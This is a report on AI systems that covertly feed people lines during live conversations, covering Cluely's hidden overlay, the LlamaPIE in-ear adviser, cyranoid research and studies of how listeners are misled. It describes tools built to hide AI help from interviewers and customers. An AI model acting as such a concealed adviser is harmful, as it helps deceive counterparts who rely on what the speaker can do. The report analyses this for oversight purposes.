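# Oversight and accountability when AI systems covertly advise people in real time

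## Who is involved and when live AI advice counts as covert

Live AI advice means suggestions an AI system gives a person during an encounter with other people, in time to change what that person says or does next. The suggestions may appear as text on a computer screen or in glasses, or come as a voice in an earpiece. The advice is covert when at least one other person in the encounter doesn't know about it, whether someone hid it on purpose or just didn't mention it.

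For example, a customer on a video sales call might object that the price is too high. Software listening on the seller's computer then displays a reply in a window that the customer cannot see. The seller reads it, changes a word or two and says it aloud. AIM Research's *This Startup Built an AI to Help You Cheat Scot-Free* describes much the same use of Cluely, a desktop program launched in April 2025, though the article mostly repeats the company's own claims.

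The software in this scene is the adviser. The seller is the advised person, the human who receives the suggestions and then speaks or acts. The customer is the counterpart, which means anyone dealing with the advised person. In other settings, the counterpart could be a patient, a pupil, an interviewer or a judge. If the microphone also picks up someone on the phone at the desk next to the customer, that person is a bystander, someone whose voice, image or data the adviser takes in although they are not part of the exchange. The operator is the organisation that supplies the adviser to the advised person or requires its use, here the seller's employer. The developer is the company that builds the adviser.

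One organisation can be both developer and operator. For example, AIM Research gives Cluely's price as $20 a month, which a seller could pay privately. Cluely would then hold both roles, and the employer may know no more about the arrangement than the customer does.

Advice is live only if it is produced during a conversation and arrives in time to affect what the person says. *How to use AI glasses as a teleprompter* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) presents the teleprompter as an easy feature to switch on, but a script written beforehand is not live advice. Gillespie and Corti (2016) point out in *The Body That Speaks* that teleprompters and prepared speeches cannot adapt to a two-way conversation. Advice can also come too late to count. *AI devices that see, listen and record* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a CNN reporter who wore Amazon's Bee, a wristband that listens and offers advice, to a board-game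 night where she mentioned moving house. When she next opened the app, it reminded her to book movers and offered advice about an anxiety she did not feel. The advice drew on the evening's conversation, but nothing she said to her friends that night depended on the device.

### How hidden the advice is, and how much of the action it supplies

Much of the dispute over Cluely confuses how much help people get from AI with whether they hide it. In 404 Media's *The man who wants AI to help you cheat on everything* (2025), the company's co-founder Roy Lee argued that people often mistake new technology for cheating, a point the company's marketing also makes. TechRadar's *This cheating app teaches all the wrong lessons about AI* replies that a calculator is just a tool, whereas Cluely hides behind the implied claim "This is me answering." It adds that secretly using a calculator in an interview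 would be the same thing. Lee is defending the amount of help and his critic is objecting to the hiding, so both could be right.

Live AI advice falls into four categories by how hidden it is, including "concealed by design" and "unmentioned." Advice is concealed by design when somebody built or arranged the tool so that others would not notice it. For example, 404 Media found that Cluely's overlay does not appear in recordings or screenshots. Advice is unmentioned when nobody took steps to hide it but nobody disclosed it either. Techlicious' *Halliday’s new G2 AI glasses want to sit in on your meetings* describes the Halliday G2, a pair of glasses without a camera that can alert the wearer when someone has made a promise without naming a deadline. A wearer who then asks "by when?" may never think to mention that the glasses prompted the question.

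A company might announce AI advice in general terms, for example with a recorded message telling callers that it uses AI to improve its service. A caller could take that to mean transcription or call routing. The advice is still covert for anyone who does not realize that the agent is receiving suggestions during the call, because the definition depends on what the other person knows rather than what the operator has published. In the most open cases, the advice is visible to everyone. Anthropic's Claude Meetings, announced in November 2026, joins calls as a virtual participant, according to HWSW's *Itt a meetingek eminens résztvevője, a Claude Meetings* (2026), so the others can at least see that it is there.

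The AI's contribution ranges from occasional reminders, to suggested sentences that the person may change, to every word the person says. A tool meant to suggest sentences for editing still supplies every word if the person never edits them.

| Example | How hidden | The AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| A seller adapts replies from an overlay that the customer cannot see | Concealed by design | Proposed sentence |
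| A job candidate reads the overlay's script aloud | Concealed by design | Every word |
| A wearer of smart glasses gets a prompt about a missing deadline and does not tell the meeting | Unmentioned | Occasional reminder |
| A call-centre agent sees suggested replies after a recorded message about AI | Announced in general terms | Proposed sentence |
| An assistant joins a video meeting as a listed participant and recaps the discussion | Visible to all | Occasional reminder |
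| A speaker explains that a program supplies the words, then repeats them | Visible to all | Every word |

The job candidate and the open speaker both take every word from a program, but only the candidate misleads anyone. Whether concealment or the AI's share of the words matters more depends on what the other person is relying on. A customer who wants to know whether a product will work needs a correct answer, and may not much care who composed it. An examiner wants to know what the candidate can do, which an AI's answer doesn't show even when its use is fully disclosed. A rule that only prohibits hiding the AI therefore doesn't meet the examiner's need, while a rule that only caps the AI's share still allows the remaining help to be hidden from the customer.

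The same product can belong in different places in the table, since its overlay may be covert in one call and open in the next. A single conversation can also be hard to place, because the other person may forget that AI is in use and be unable to tell how much it contributes. Lee used Cluely while 404 Media interviewed him, and he told the reporter so. The reporter forgot until transcribing the answers, and could then conclude only that "some portion" of them came from AI.

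### Cyranoids and echoborgs

People were passing off a hidden partner's words as their own long before language models existed. Psychologists have studied the practice on and off since November 1977, when Stanley Milgram, best known for his obedience experiments, began work on it with students in a graduate course on mass media at the City University of New York. *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication* (Corti, 2015) reconstructs the work from Milgram's papers. One person sat in another room, heard the conversation through a microphone and spoke into a radio transmitter. A second person wore an earpiece and immediately repeated the words to a listener. Milgram called the pair a "cyranoid", after the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which a poet gives a handsome but tongue-tied nobleman lines to court Roxane.

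Listeners did not notice that the words came from someone else. In one pilot, panels of teachers interviewed children aged 11 and 12, and Milgram supplied some of the answers. Afterwards he told the teachers that something about the interviews had been very unusual and asked what it was. None came close, though one had seen an earpiece and suspected a hearing disability.

Milgram never published this work in a journal, and he died in 1984. Three decades later, Corti and his supervisor, Alex Gillespie, repeated the pilots with better controls. Jarrett (2015) summarises the results in *No one noticed when this man's speech was fed to him*. Forty people each talked for ten minutes with a 26-year-old man. With half of them, he spoke only words that a woman in the next room sent him by radio, and nobody guessed. In a further study, a man of 37 and a boy of 12 faced panels of questioners, sometimes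 speaking their own words and sometimes each other's. When the researchers asked them directly, the questioners suspected a hidden source no more often in the cyranoid conditions than when the speakers used their own words.

These listeners had no reason to be suspicious, and people in 2026 who have read about hidden overlays may be warier. But another of Milgram's demonstrations suggests that a warning may not be enough. He told a listener that the woman opposite was repeating someone else's words. The listener refused to believe it, and the woman then brought out the radio device.

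An echoborg is a person who speaks words supplied by an AI system. In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) created the first echoborgs by having a chatbot supply the words instead of a hidden person, and tested whether listeners could tell. They define an echoborg as a human whose words a program determines "entirely or partially", so the term covers much more than recitation. A seller who reads out a suggested reply is an echoborg while reading it.

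The idea of a sliding share also comes from Milgram. In a 1979 grant application, which the US National Science Foundation rejected, he proposed to study a "cyranic continuum" in which speakers could choose when to add their own words. Corti is unimpressed by the plan because Milgram wanted to measure how "effective" such speakers were without saying at what. Milgram also considered a speaker who would listen to several experts and choose which of their suggestions to use. Products now on sale are closer to this than to strict repetition, and the advised person has to decide whether to use each suggestion.

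### What companies sell now

Cluely is the best-documented of the screen overlays, partly because its founders courted attention. Columbia University suspended Lee after he built a tool for cheating in programming interviews. Morris (2025) reported in *Fortune* that he then raised $5.3 million for Cluely with the promise that users could cheat on "literally everything". Within months, a round led by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz raised another $15 million. SFist's *Tech bro builds app to cheat on everything* (2025) reports that by July 2025 the company had rebranded its product as a productivity tool, and another Columbia student had built an app to detect such hidden assistants.

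The most useful independent test is an early one, from April 2025, when a 404 Media reporter used a trial version of Cluely in a mock job interview with a colleague. After each question he pressed two keys, and the overlay showed a script in bright text to read verbatim, with the reasoning in darker text below. Each answer took 20 seconds to generate, while the two men stared at each other. The answers looked like what ChatGPT would produce if the question were typed into it, and Lee agreed that this was "essentially" how the system worked. He said that it ran much faster when it only listened and did not record the screen, and that cutting the delay was the company's top priority.

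Practised cyranoid speakers trail their source by about a quarter of a second, so a 20-second delay would have exposed the arrangement in any of Milgram's experiments. But the 20-second delay comes from a 2025 trial version, and such a delay can't be relied on to expose a user in late 2026.

Lee's figures for Cluely should be treated with caution. In the summer of 2025 he told a TechCrunch reporter that the company's annual recurring revenue, meaning current sales projected over twelve months, had doubled in a week to $7 million. *Cluely CEO Roy Lee Admits Lying About $7M Revenue Numbers Last Year* (Speak, 2026) reports that he admitted on 5 March 2026 that this was false. He called it "the only blatantly dishonest thing I've said publicly online" and put the true figure at $5.2 million, according to Telecom Live's *Silicon Valley’s hottest AI metric is also its least trusted*. The corrected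 figure also rests on Lee's word, and Accounting Today quotes a Stanford professor, Chuck Eesley, on the lack of any audit requirement for this measure. An employer or school that needs to know how fast or how detectable such a product is should test it rather than rely on the company's account.

AI glasses bring the overlay into face-to-face meetings. Halliday announced the G2 in July 2026 with software called Meeting Flow, which answers factual questions, restates decisions and tracks unresolved points while people are talking. Its chief operating officer told Techlicious that the company wants to extend this to interviews, negotiations and doctor's visits, none of which the product supported at the time. Larger firms are selling the hardware for other purposes. Meta has sold millions of AI glasses, according to Eadicicco. Google's first models went up for pre-order in November 2026 at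 $400 or more, with translation as a main attraction. Schenck (2026), in *Google's Intelligent Eyewear is great at translation*, would not use them to hold a conversation. Although translation is not advice, glasses that can translate a conversation can already follow it closely enough to support live advice.

Call-centre assistants attract less notice because the employer installs them and the caller never sees them. The software follows the call and displays suggested replies or reminders on the agent's screen. The employer chooses the software and can require agents to use it and follow its suggestions, so an agent may not be free to stop using it in the way that a person who buys Cluely is.

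### Why existing rules fit badly

An ordinary chatbot rule requires a company to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. The customer in the sales call is dealing with a human, so a notice saying otherwise would be false. Only the seller is in direct contact with the AI system, and the seller already knows about it. A company could therefore comply fully with such a rule without the customer learning that an AI system is advising the seller.

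Rules on human advisers do cover the three-sided situation. Courts, professions and employers have long dealt with interpreters, lawyers who whisper to clients, and supervisors who listen in on trainees' calls. They control the advice largely through the adviser, who has a name, can explain afterwards what they said and why, and can lose a licence or a job. They can't control an AI adviser in this way. Anyone can question the system afterwards, but its reply is newly generated text, not a memory of the conversation. Any penalty has to fall on the advised person, the operator or the developer.

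Older rules also implicitly relied on human accomplices being scarce. Cyrano had to be present, willing and good with words, and any human accomplice might refuse or later confess. A $20 AI subscription removes that check because it replaces the accomplice.

People are answerable for what they say, whoever composed it. This principle is a sound starting point for blame, but it covers only part of the problem, so it does not by itself make a special rule unnecessary. Politicians deliver speechwriters' lines without deceiving anyone, but audiences know that speechwriters exist, and a speech does not adjust to a listener's last remark, as live AI advice can. Holding the seller responsible for every word also does nothing for the bystander whose voice went into the system, and it does not tell the customer whose judgement they were weighing.

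### The order of the tasks

Anyone deciding whether to allow, restrict or forbid live advice first needs to know what the AI system takes in, when it offers suggestions and how quickly. They need this to judge how the advice affects the counterpart and whether the use is acceptable at all. Consent comes next, because the microphone collects voices before any suggestion appears. Disclosure is a separate step, since a person may agree to be recorded without learning that the recording feeds live suggestions to the other side. The advised person then needs protection against over-reliance, which means following advice when their own judgement would have been better. Checks and records of the advice have to be in place before anything goes wrong, or nobody will be able to establish afterwards who should answer for what the advised person did.

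The conditions for live AI advice will differ by setting. Service work, care, tutoring and coaching can accommodate a good deal of it if the terms are right. In exams, job interviews and testimony, the performance must be the person's own, so the task is mostly to keep the adviser out.

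## How a live adviser decides when to speak and what to say

In *LlamaPIE*, Chen, Batchelder and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington published the parts, timings and training data of an in-ear adviser they built, also called LlamaPIE. The system follows a conversation and occasionally plays one to three words into the wearer's ear. Because the wearer never asks for help, LlamaPIE has to decide when to speak as well as what to say, and its designers gave these two jobs to two different language models.

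### From sound to a hint in the ear

The system repeats five steps for as long as the conversation lasts:

1. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text while people talk, in chunks of 960 milliseconds (ms).
2. A second program works out who is speaking, so that the transcript keeps the wearer's words apart from everyone else's.
3. At each silence, a small language model judges whether the wearer needs help. This is the gate, the part of an adviser that decides whether to offer a hint at a given moment. It has about one billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts in training.
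4. If the gate fires, a larger model with eight billion parameters writes a hint of one to three words.
5. A speech synthesiser reads the hint aloud through a bone-conduction headset, which leaves the wearer's ears open to the conversation.

The gate works on text, so the system has to represent silence in the transcript by inserting a marker for every half-second of it. The gate makes a decision only at these markers. Gaps between speakers and hesitations in mid-sentence produce the same marker, so the gate must rely on the surrounding words to distinguish a dramatic pause from a struggle to recall a name.

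The larger model can override the gate by writing nothing, and Chen and colleagues trained it partly on moments where silence was the right output. When they ran the system on 100 recorded practice job interviews, the gate fired 222 times and the larger model produced 101 hints. Both models also receive a record of the hints already given. Without that record, the gate fired 530 times. The team had found that a system without one tends to repeat its help at nearby points in the conversation.

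Both models learned from invented conversations. The team knew of no large collection of real conversations with whispered help, so they had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write nearly 9,000 dialogues that included the whispers. The gate therefore learned to recognise moments when Claude would insert a hint.

### The memory profile

LlamaPIE also receives a memory profile, a short text about the wearer's background and two recent events. One sample profile is about Xiao Ming, an environmental engineer, and mentions his mother's interest in astronomy and a trip he took to the Cocos Islands with his neighbour, Liu Lin. In the matching dialogue, he gives a talk on marine reserves and someone asks whether he travelled alone. He says that he went with his neighbour, and the adviser whispers "Liu Lin". The name came from the profile, as nobody had said it in the conversation. The profile also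 contains details about his mother and his neighbour, who aren't present.

Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, measured how much the hints depend on this profile. They rebuilt the two-model design and tested it on LlamaPIE's released dialogues, which include a reference hint at every point where the wearer needs one. The eight-billion-parameter model reproduced the reference hint word for word in 29.5% of cases with the profile and 4.7% without it. Another person's profile did no better than no profile, so the gain comes from facts about the wearer, not from a longer prompt. A model one-eighth the size matched the larger one on this measure when given the wearer's profile.

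The dataset exaggerates the need for personal data, since Claude had access to the profile when it wrote the dialogues, and the exact hint appears in the profile about half the time. A call-centre adviser that draws on product manuals would probably need far less personal data. But an adviser that reminds people of names and dates gets most of its value from the profile, so its developer has a strong reason to collect more personal data.

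Two further results from Talukder and Haque could help an operator limit this. The gate barely improved when it was also given the profile, so a system can withhold the profile until the gate triggers a hint. And when the researchers gave the hint writer only the five facts that seemed most relevant, out of about twelve, exact matches fell by just 1.4 percentage points. Selecting facts this way limits what goes into each prompt, but the system still has to store the full profile to choose from it.

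Some designs also keep profiles of the counterpart. *SocialMind* (2024) describes augmented-reality glasses that suggest conversation topics. After each conversation, a language model extracts both people's interests and backgrounds and stores them under each person's identity. When the two next meet, the glasses match the counterpart's face and load the stored profile. The matching happens on the glasses, and the designers rule out searching social networks by face, but the counterpart's details are still stored in someone else's database.

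### How long a hint takes

Chen and colleagues report each component's speed on a computer with an Apple M2 chip. Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so dividing the number of tokens by the speed in tokens per second gives the delay.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Filling one chunk of audio | 960 ms |
| Recognising the speech | 20 ms |
| Separating the speakers | 6 ms |
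| Gate verdict on one token, at 38.7 tokens a second | 26 ms |
| Writing three tokens, at 14.2 tokens a second | 211 ms |
| Synthesising the spoken hint | 37 ms |
| Total | about 1,260 ms |

That comes to roughly 1.3 seconds before the hint starts to play. Three-quarters of it is the wait for a chunk of audio to fill, so a faster computer would help less than one might expect. The delay could be shorter, since a word spoken at the end of a chunk hardly waits, and with an average wait the total drops to about 0.8 seconds. It could also be longer, because a chunk of speech usually gives the gate several tokens to process, a phrase like "Markov decision process" may need more than three tokens, and the wireless headset adds its own delay. The wearer then needs about 0.7 seconds to hear the hint.

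Chen and colleagues report no measurement of the whole chain that could confirm or rule out the estimate. The closest measurement they report is the time between the end of a question and the start of the wearer's answer, which averaged 3.29 seconds without help and 4.89 seconds with the adviser. The extra 1.6 seconds is consistent with the estimate but doesn't confirm it, because the wearer spent some of that time listening to the hint and thinking about it. The times also varied widely between answers.

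Other prototypes show that the figure for a single component can understate the total delay. The software behind *OpenGlass* (2026), a visual assistant built into glasses, takes 692 ms to produce its first sound when the image is already on the computer. Capturing the image on the glasses, sending it over Wi-Fi and preparing it brings the total to about 1.11 seconds. In *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026), a gaze-tracking assistant usually completed its speech exchange in under 2 seconds, but the full process averaged 4.1 seconds. Anyone who tests a product for a school or an employer should time it from the counterpart's last word to the first word of the hint.

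Ordinary conversation moves faster than any of these. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) notes that the gap between speakers is well under a second, and that delays of more than a second begin to feel disruptive. A hint that takes 1.3 seconds arrives after a fluent speaker would have started to answer, so the wearer has to stall. In one recorded LlamaPIE trial, the questioner asked what the outer boundary of the solar system was called. The wearer said they didn't remember, paused, and received the hint "Oort cloud". They then answered that, "if i'm remembering correctly", it was called the Oort cloud.

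Designers can also save time by having the system start before the speaker finishes. *SocialMind* takes 2.8 seconds on average when a language model writes the suggestion, compared with 50 ms when the system can reuse a stored answer to a similar remark. To hide the longer delay, the glasses send unfinished sentences to the model every two seconds so that it can infer what the speaker means. The wearer may then be reading advice about a remark the speaker has not finished.

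### The 15-person study

Chen and colleagues tested their adviser, LlamaPIE, on 15 people. Each participant spent three to five minutes reading about a topic, such as quantum physics or the life of a fictional architect, and then answered one easy and two difficult questions in a casual conversation. They did this once without help, once with LlamaPIE and once with GPT-4o (the model then behind ChatGPT) open in a web page, with a different topic each time.

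Participants answered 37.0% of the questions correctly on their own, 86.7% with LlamaPIE and 88.9% with GPT-4o. Each person answered three questions, so the two assistants differed by one answer out of 45. GPT-4o disrupted the conversation much more. Participants who consulted it took 13.38 seconds on average to start answering, and they rated it 4.73 out of 5 for disruption, against 2.4 for LlamaPIE. Five participants also tried asking GPT-4o aloud, which the others in the conversation could hear. An adviser that needs no request avoids this giveaway, which is what makes covert use practical.

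The study is good evidence that people can hear a whispered answer and work it into what they are saying, but much weaker evidence that live advice improves conversations in general. The questions had factual answers that fit into three words. The paper's appendix lists the reading material as the adviser's memory, so the system apparently held the text the participants were being tested on. Everyone also did the unaided round first, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

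The team did not test whether an unsuspecting counterpart would notice the help, and the headset was in plain view. They also did not plant wrong hints, so the rise to 87% can't show whether wearers would have rejected a bad one, which is the central question about over-reliance.

### Measuring the errors

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a gate. Only about 12% of pauses in LlamaPIE's dialogues need a hint, so a gate that never fired would be right 88% of the time. Talukder and Haque instead counted each kind of error over 28,058 pauses, or decision points, of which 3,356 needed a hint and 24,702 did not. Their main two-model system has a gate and a hint writer, each with one billion parameters. The gate scores every pause from 0 to 1 and fires when the score reaches a threshold, here 0.60.

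| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gate recall | Hints given where needed ÷ all pauses that needed one | 2,816 ÷ 3,356 = 83.9% |
| False-alarm rate | Hints given where not needed ÷ all pauses that needed none | 866 ÷ 24,702 = 3.5% |
| End-to-end exact match | Needed hints identical to the reference ÷ all pauses that needed one | 879 ÷ 3,356 = 26.2% |
| End-to-end precision | Needed hints identical to the reference ÷ all hints given | 879 ÷ 3,682 = 23.9% |

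The percentages, the totals and the 3,682 hints come from the paper, and the other counts are calculated from them. All the figures describe the same system at the same threshold. As a check, the exact-match rate and the precision both give 879 identical hints. The paper also describes a single model that does both jobs and scores somewhat higher, but its figures can't be combined with these because they describe a different system.

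A low false-alarm rate can still mean that many hints are unneeded. The adviser gave a hint in 3.5% of the pauses that needed none. Because those pauses are about seven times as common as pauses that need a hint, the 866 false alarms made up 23.5% of all hints given. A buyer should ask for this share as well as the false-alarm rate.

End-to-end exact match is gate recall multiplied by the share of correctly timed hints that match the reference, here 0.839 × 0.312, or about 26.2%. Developers who test the hint writer alone leave out gate recall. This writer would reach 29.7% with a perfect gate, but users would not get that performance because the actual gate misses some of the moments that call for a hint.

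Exact match is a harsh measure because it counts synonyms and differently worded but equally helpful reminders as failures. Talukder and Haque call it a strict lower bound on usefulness. When they prompted the writer at all 3,356 of the right moments, 29.7% of its hints matched the reference exactly, 17.8% partly overlapped with it, 35.9% gave a different answer with some basis in the material, and 16.6% were hallucinations that the model had made up.

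Human raters also saw differences that exact match does not measure. They scored hints from 1 to 5 according to whether the user in the dialogue went on to use them. The eight-billion-parameter writer averaged 4.01 and the one-billion-parameter writer 3.60, although the two tied on exact match. Without the profile, the larger writer still averaged 3.18, although under 5% of its hints matched. These ratings deserve only modest weight because most came from one person, they covered 32 dialogues, and the researchers stopped collecting them early after looking at some of the scores.

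A deeper problem with labeling which pauses "needed" a hint is that people disagree about timing. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, asked 89 people to hold typed group chats, write messages that an AI system could usefully have added, and mark where each message belonged. Group members all chose the same best point for only 30% of the messages, although 77% had at least one point that everyone found acceptable. Some false alarms are therefore hints that came slightly early or late. When Chen and colleagues allowed their gate to be off by one turn, the share of its interventions that counted as correct rose from about 75% to more than 90%.

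AI systems that judge timing live tend to speak too soon. Wang and colleagues tested 15 general-purpose models and found that they placed 46.4% of messages before any participant's acceptable window had opened, and only 1.0% after every window had closed. The models' written reasoning nearly always included an argument that the message was relevant, and almost never mentioned the option of waiting. Untrained people did only slightly better on the same task. The messages were long and appeared in typed chats, so the percentages don't apply to three-word whispers, but the tendency to treat relevance as reason enough to speak probably does.

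Real conversations may also be harder for a gate to judge than invented ones. Talukder and Haque trained a gate on recordings of real meetings and counted a pause as suitable if the wearer went on to mention something from their own profile. When the gate compared a suitable pause with an unsuitable one, it scored the suitable one higher 83.5% of the time. A simple statistical formula that used eleven observable features of the meeting, and no language model, did so 82.9% of the time. An operator should be wary of a gate that has done well only on dialogues that another model wrote.

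### What an operator settles by choosing a design

An adviser like LlamaPIE has to process everything that everyone says, because the gate needs the conversation so far at every pause. In the Talukder and Haque test, the system gave no hint at 87% of pauses, but it had still processed all the words before them.

The alternative is to let the advised person ask for each hint, for instance by pressing a button on a watch. Zhu and Callison-Burch (2025), in *Overhearing LLM Agents*, cite an earlier experiment in which this cut the number of activations to one-fifth. It may reduce listening far less. They point out that people often press the button after the relevant words have been spoken, so the device may need to keep a rolling recording of recent conversation.

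Storage is a separate choice. The LlamaPIE prototype uses a profile supplied beforehand and does not add to it. A system that updates profiles automatically, as *SocialMind* does, creates a lasting record about the people in every conversation. An operator should set separate storage limits for the audio, the transcript, the profile and the log of hints, since a later audit may need the log but will rarely need the audio.

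Whether the conversation leaves the device depends largely on the hardware. LlamaPIE runs entirely on the wearer's own equipment, but its two language models need up to 11.4 gigabytes of memory in total, so they require a good laptop rather than an earpiece. On an ordinary four-core processor, Talukder and Haque's single-model version took 1.8 seconds to judge each pause and another 7.8 seconds to write a hint, which is far too slow for live use. Such delays encourage designers to use remote servers. *SocialMind* processes video on the glasses but sends text from the conversation to a language model elsewhere, so a claim that an adviser "works on the device" needs checking for each kind of data.

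Somebody also has to set the gate's threshold, and the people affected have different interests. A missed hint leaves the wearer no worse off than without an adviser, whereas a false alarm can interrupt the conversation for everybody. In the test above, a stricter threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would have cut unneeded hints from 866 to about 250 and exact matches from 879 to about 710. A sales manager might prefer the looser threshold and a customer the stricter one, but only the developer, the operator or the advised person can choose. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), on smart glasses, recommends that wearers be able to see which cue changed the system's behaviour and switch that kind of inference off.

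Rules should fix the false-alarm rate rather than the threshold. To hold false alarms to 2%, Talukder and Haque needed thresholds ranging from 0.205 to 0.725 across six gates. If an operator approves a threshold of 0.60 and the developer then replaces the model, the adviser can behave quite differently at the same threshold, so the false-alarm rate needs to be measured again after each replacement.

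The advised person has very little time to judge a hint. Chen and colleagues print three conversations from their study, containing eight hints. Judging by the silence markers, the wearers resumed speaking within about a second and a half each time, and sometimes at once. In at least seven of the eight cases, they used the words they had just heard. A three-word hint has no room for a source or a warning that the system is unsure, so an invented name sounds the same as a correct one.

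Suggestions on the *SocialMind* display can run to 70 words, which take 21 seconds to read at the 200 words a minute its designers assume, but the display can refresh every three seconds regardless of length. An operator can't expect a person in mid-conversation to verify advice at that speed. If a wrong hint could do real harm, the operator needs to test the adviser on that kind of question beforehand or forbid hints on it.

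## Judging what hidden advice does to the other person

Hidden advice can harm the other person, wrong them, or do neither. It harms them if it leaves them worse off, for instance because they paid more than they otherwise would have. It wrongs them if it misleads them about something they were entitled to rely on, even if they lose nothing. For example, a woman who spends a pleasant evening with a man whose jokes all came through an earpiece may have lost nothing, but she could fairly complain if she found out.

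Hiding an adviser has a different effect from the advice itself. If an adviser gives a seller a wrong figure and the customer buys because of it, the error causes the harm whether or not the adviser is hidden. Concealment adds to the harm only if the customer would have acted differently had they known about the adviser.

### Whether the counterpart can tell

Hiding an adviser would rarely work if the other person could usually detect it. Corti and Gillespie tested whether people could do so in their three echoborg experiments, using chatbots of the time, which were far worse at conversation than current systems. In each experiment, some participants read the chatbot's replies on a screen, while others sat facing a woman who repeated the replies she heard through an earpiece.

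| What participants knew | What the researchers counted | Replies on a screen | Replies spoken by a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two partners was a chatbot | Correctly picked out the human | 21 of 21 | 18 of 20 |
| The partner was either repeating a chatbot's words or imitating a chatbot | Believed it was an imitation | 11 of 30 | 22 of 28 |
| Nothing about chatbots | Said they felt they had talked to a computer | 14 of 21 | 3 of 20 |

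The first experiment was a Turing test, in which a judge talks to a person and a program and has to say which is which. Having a woman speak the chatbot's words did not help it pass, although judges rated it as more human-like than when its words appeared on screen (4.05 out of 10, against 2.14). In the second experiment, the partner was always repeating a chatbot's words, but most people who sat opposite the woman thought the words were her own.

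The third experiment is the closest to covert advice, because the participants had no warning and believed they were chatting with another volunteer for ten minutes. Only 15% of those who faced the woman sensed a machine, compared with 67% of those who read the same chatbots' replies on a screen.

They still noticed that something was wrong. Fifteen of the 20 suspected that she was acting or following a script. Three guessed that the study was about people with a disability, such as autism or a speech impairment, and four that it was about shy people. They also felt less comfortable than the screen readers (3.44 out of 10 against 5.52). The chatbots often broke the norms of conversation, and their replies took four to six seconds on average.

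The discomfort is weak evidence about current advisers, whose suggestions usually make sense. But people would probably still explain oddness the same way. Someone who hears a strange pause or phrase attributes it to the speaker, who may then seem rude, nervous or ill. Corti and Gillespie add that people in a laboratory half expect actors, so even fewer might suspect a performance at an ordinary party.

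Knowing the advised person well may not help much either. Graf, Beinstingel and colleagues (2026), in *Students' Perception Accuracy of Partners' AI Use*, followed 103 pairs of students who spent a month programming a computer game together. Most of the pairs already knew each other. Each student reported how they used AI for ten kinds of task and estimated how their partner used it. Their estimates mostly matched their own use, with a typical correlation of 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match. Once the researchers removed that influence, the estimates were only weakly related to what the partner reported, with a correlation of 0.16 in mid-project and 0.23 near the end. If people judge others the same way in conversation, those who never use live advice will tend to assume that nobody else is using it.

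These mistakes may do harm even when nobody means to deceive. Pairs who disagreed at the start about which of them relied more on AI tended to get lower marks, mainly when they had also done badly in an earlier programming test. Graf and colleagues suggest that students who misjudge a partner's reliance on AI may divide the work badly or check too little of it. But the overall link was weak, the data came from the students' own reports, and poor communication might explain both the misjudgments and the worse games.

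### How the words change the counterpart's beliefs

Someone who doesn't suspect that an AI is advising the speaker will treat the AI's words as evidence about the speaker. The best measurements of this effect come from writing, not live speech. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about their opinions on political issues. An AI model then wrote its own version from the writer's rating, notes or paragraph, and the writer edited this version until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI might be involved.

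On all 29 measures, AI help changed how readers saw the writers and their opinions. On scales from 0 to 100, writers with AI help seemed 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their politics, and their paragraphs seemed 23.4 points more informative. Readers also guessed that these writers were better educated and had higher incomes.

The writers could have corrected these impressions, but they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of those edits were light. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, even though most disliked the idea of AI making them seem more extreme. With 669 new writers, the researchers tried pop-up warnings, including one that AI tends to exaggerate political opinions. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited or which version they preferred.

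Changing the model worked better than warning the writer. An instruction to preserve the writer's stance did not work, but when the researchers generated several drafts and had a trained scoring system pick the least distorting one, the exaggeration fell by 55%. The share of writers who preferred the AI version also fell, from 59% to 49%, so developers who want satisfied users have a reason to leave the distortion in.

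If people at a keyboard rarely correct what an AI system implies about them, someone with only a second or two to react in conversation will probably do so even less often. But a hint of one to three words leaves much less room for distortion than a paragraph, and the counterpart is likely to get a more accurate picture of the person when the AI supplies less. The average distortion on the 0-to-100 scales was 10.5 points when the model started from only a rating and 4.8 when it rewrote the person's own paragraph.

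Larger distortions in readers' impressions of writers also went with larger changes in readers' decisions and opinions. In one experiment, 802 readers decided how much of 20p to pass to a paragraph's author. They were told that the money would be tripled and that the author could return some of it. Readers passed 1.56p more to AI-assisted writers. The difference was 0.58p where the AI had distorted their impressions little and 2.49p where it had distorted them a lot. In another experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with political claims before and after reading a paragraph. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale. The difference was 2.87 points where distortion was high and not significant where it was low.

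Röttger and colleagues conclude that the effects come from distortion rather than from AI help itself. That conclusion may be too strong, because the AI distorted impressions most when the person's own writing was weak, and some of the extra trust and persuasion may reflect good prose replacing poor prose. Either way, readers gave real money based on qualities that the writer's own words had not shown.

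Live rephrasing can also make a conversation better for the counterpart. In an October 2022 experiment with 1,574 participants, reported in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired people who disagreed about US gun regulation and had them talk by text. In some pairs, GPT-3, an early large language model, regularly gave one person three alternatives to a message before they sent it. One restated the partner's point, another acknowledged the partner's right to a different view, and the third was more polite. The person could send or edit any of them, or keep the original.

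When people received at least one AI suggestion, their partners rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher on an index that included feeling "heard and understood". The partners also scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect political opponents, and about 6 points higher in conversations with all four suggestions. The AI help did not change views on gun policy any more than an unassisted chat did. Nearly three months later, the researchers found no sign that the benefits had lasted.

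According to the paper, participants accepted 1,798 of the 2,742 rephrasings suggested to them, or about two-thirds. BYU, where most of the researchers worked, mistakenly announced that participants had accepted 2,742. Both of the paper's figures may be double counts. The paper elsewhere says that rephrasings replaced 899 messages, exactly half of 1,798, and its group sizes imply about 1,300 rounds of suggestions, roughly half of 2,742. Even if so, the acceptance rate would still be about two-thirds.

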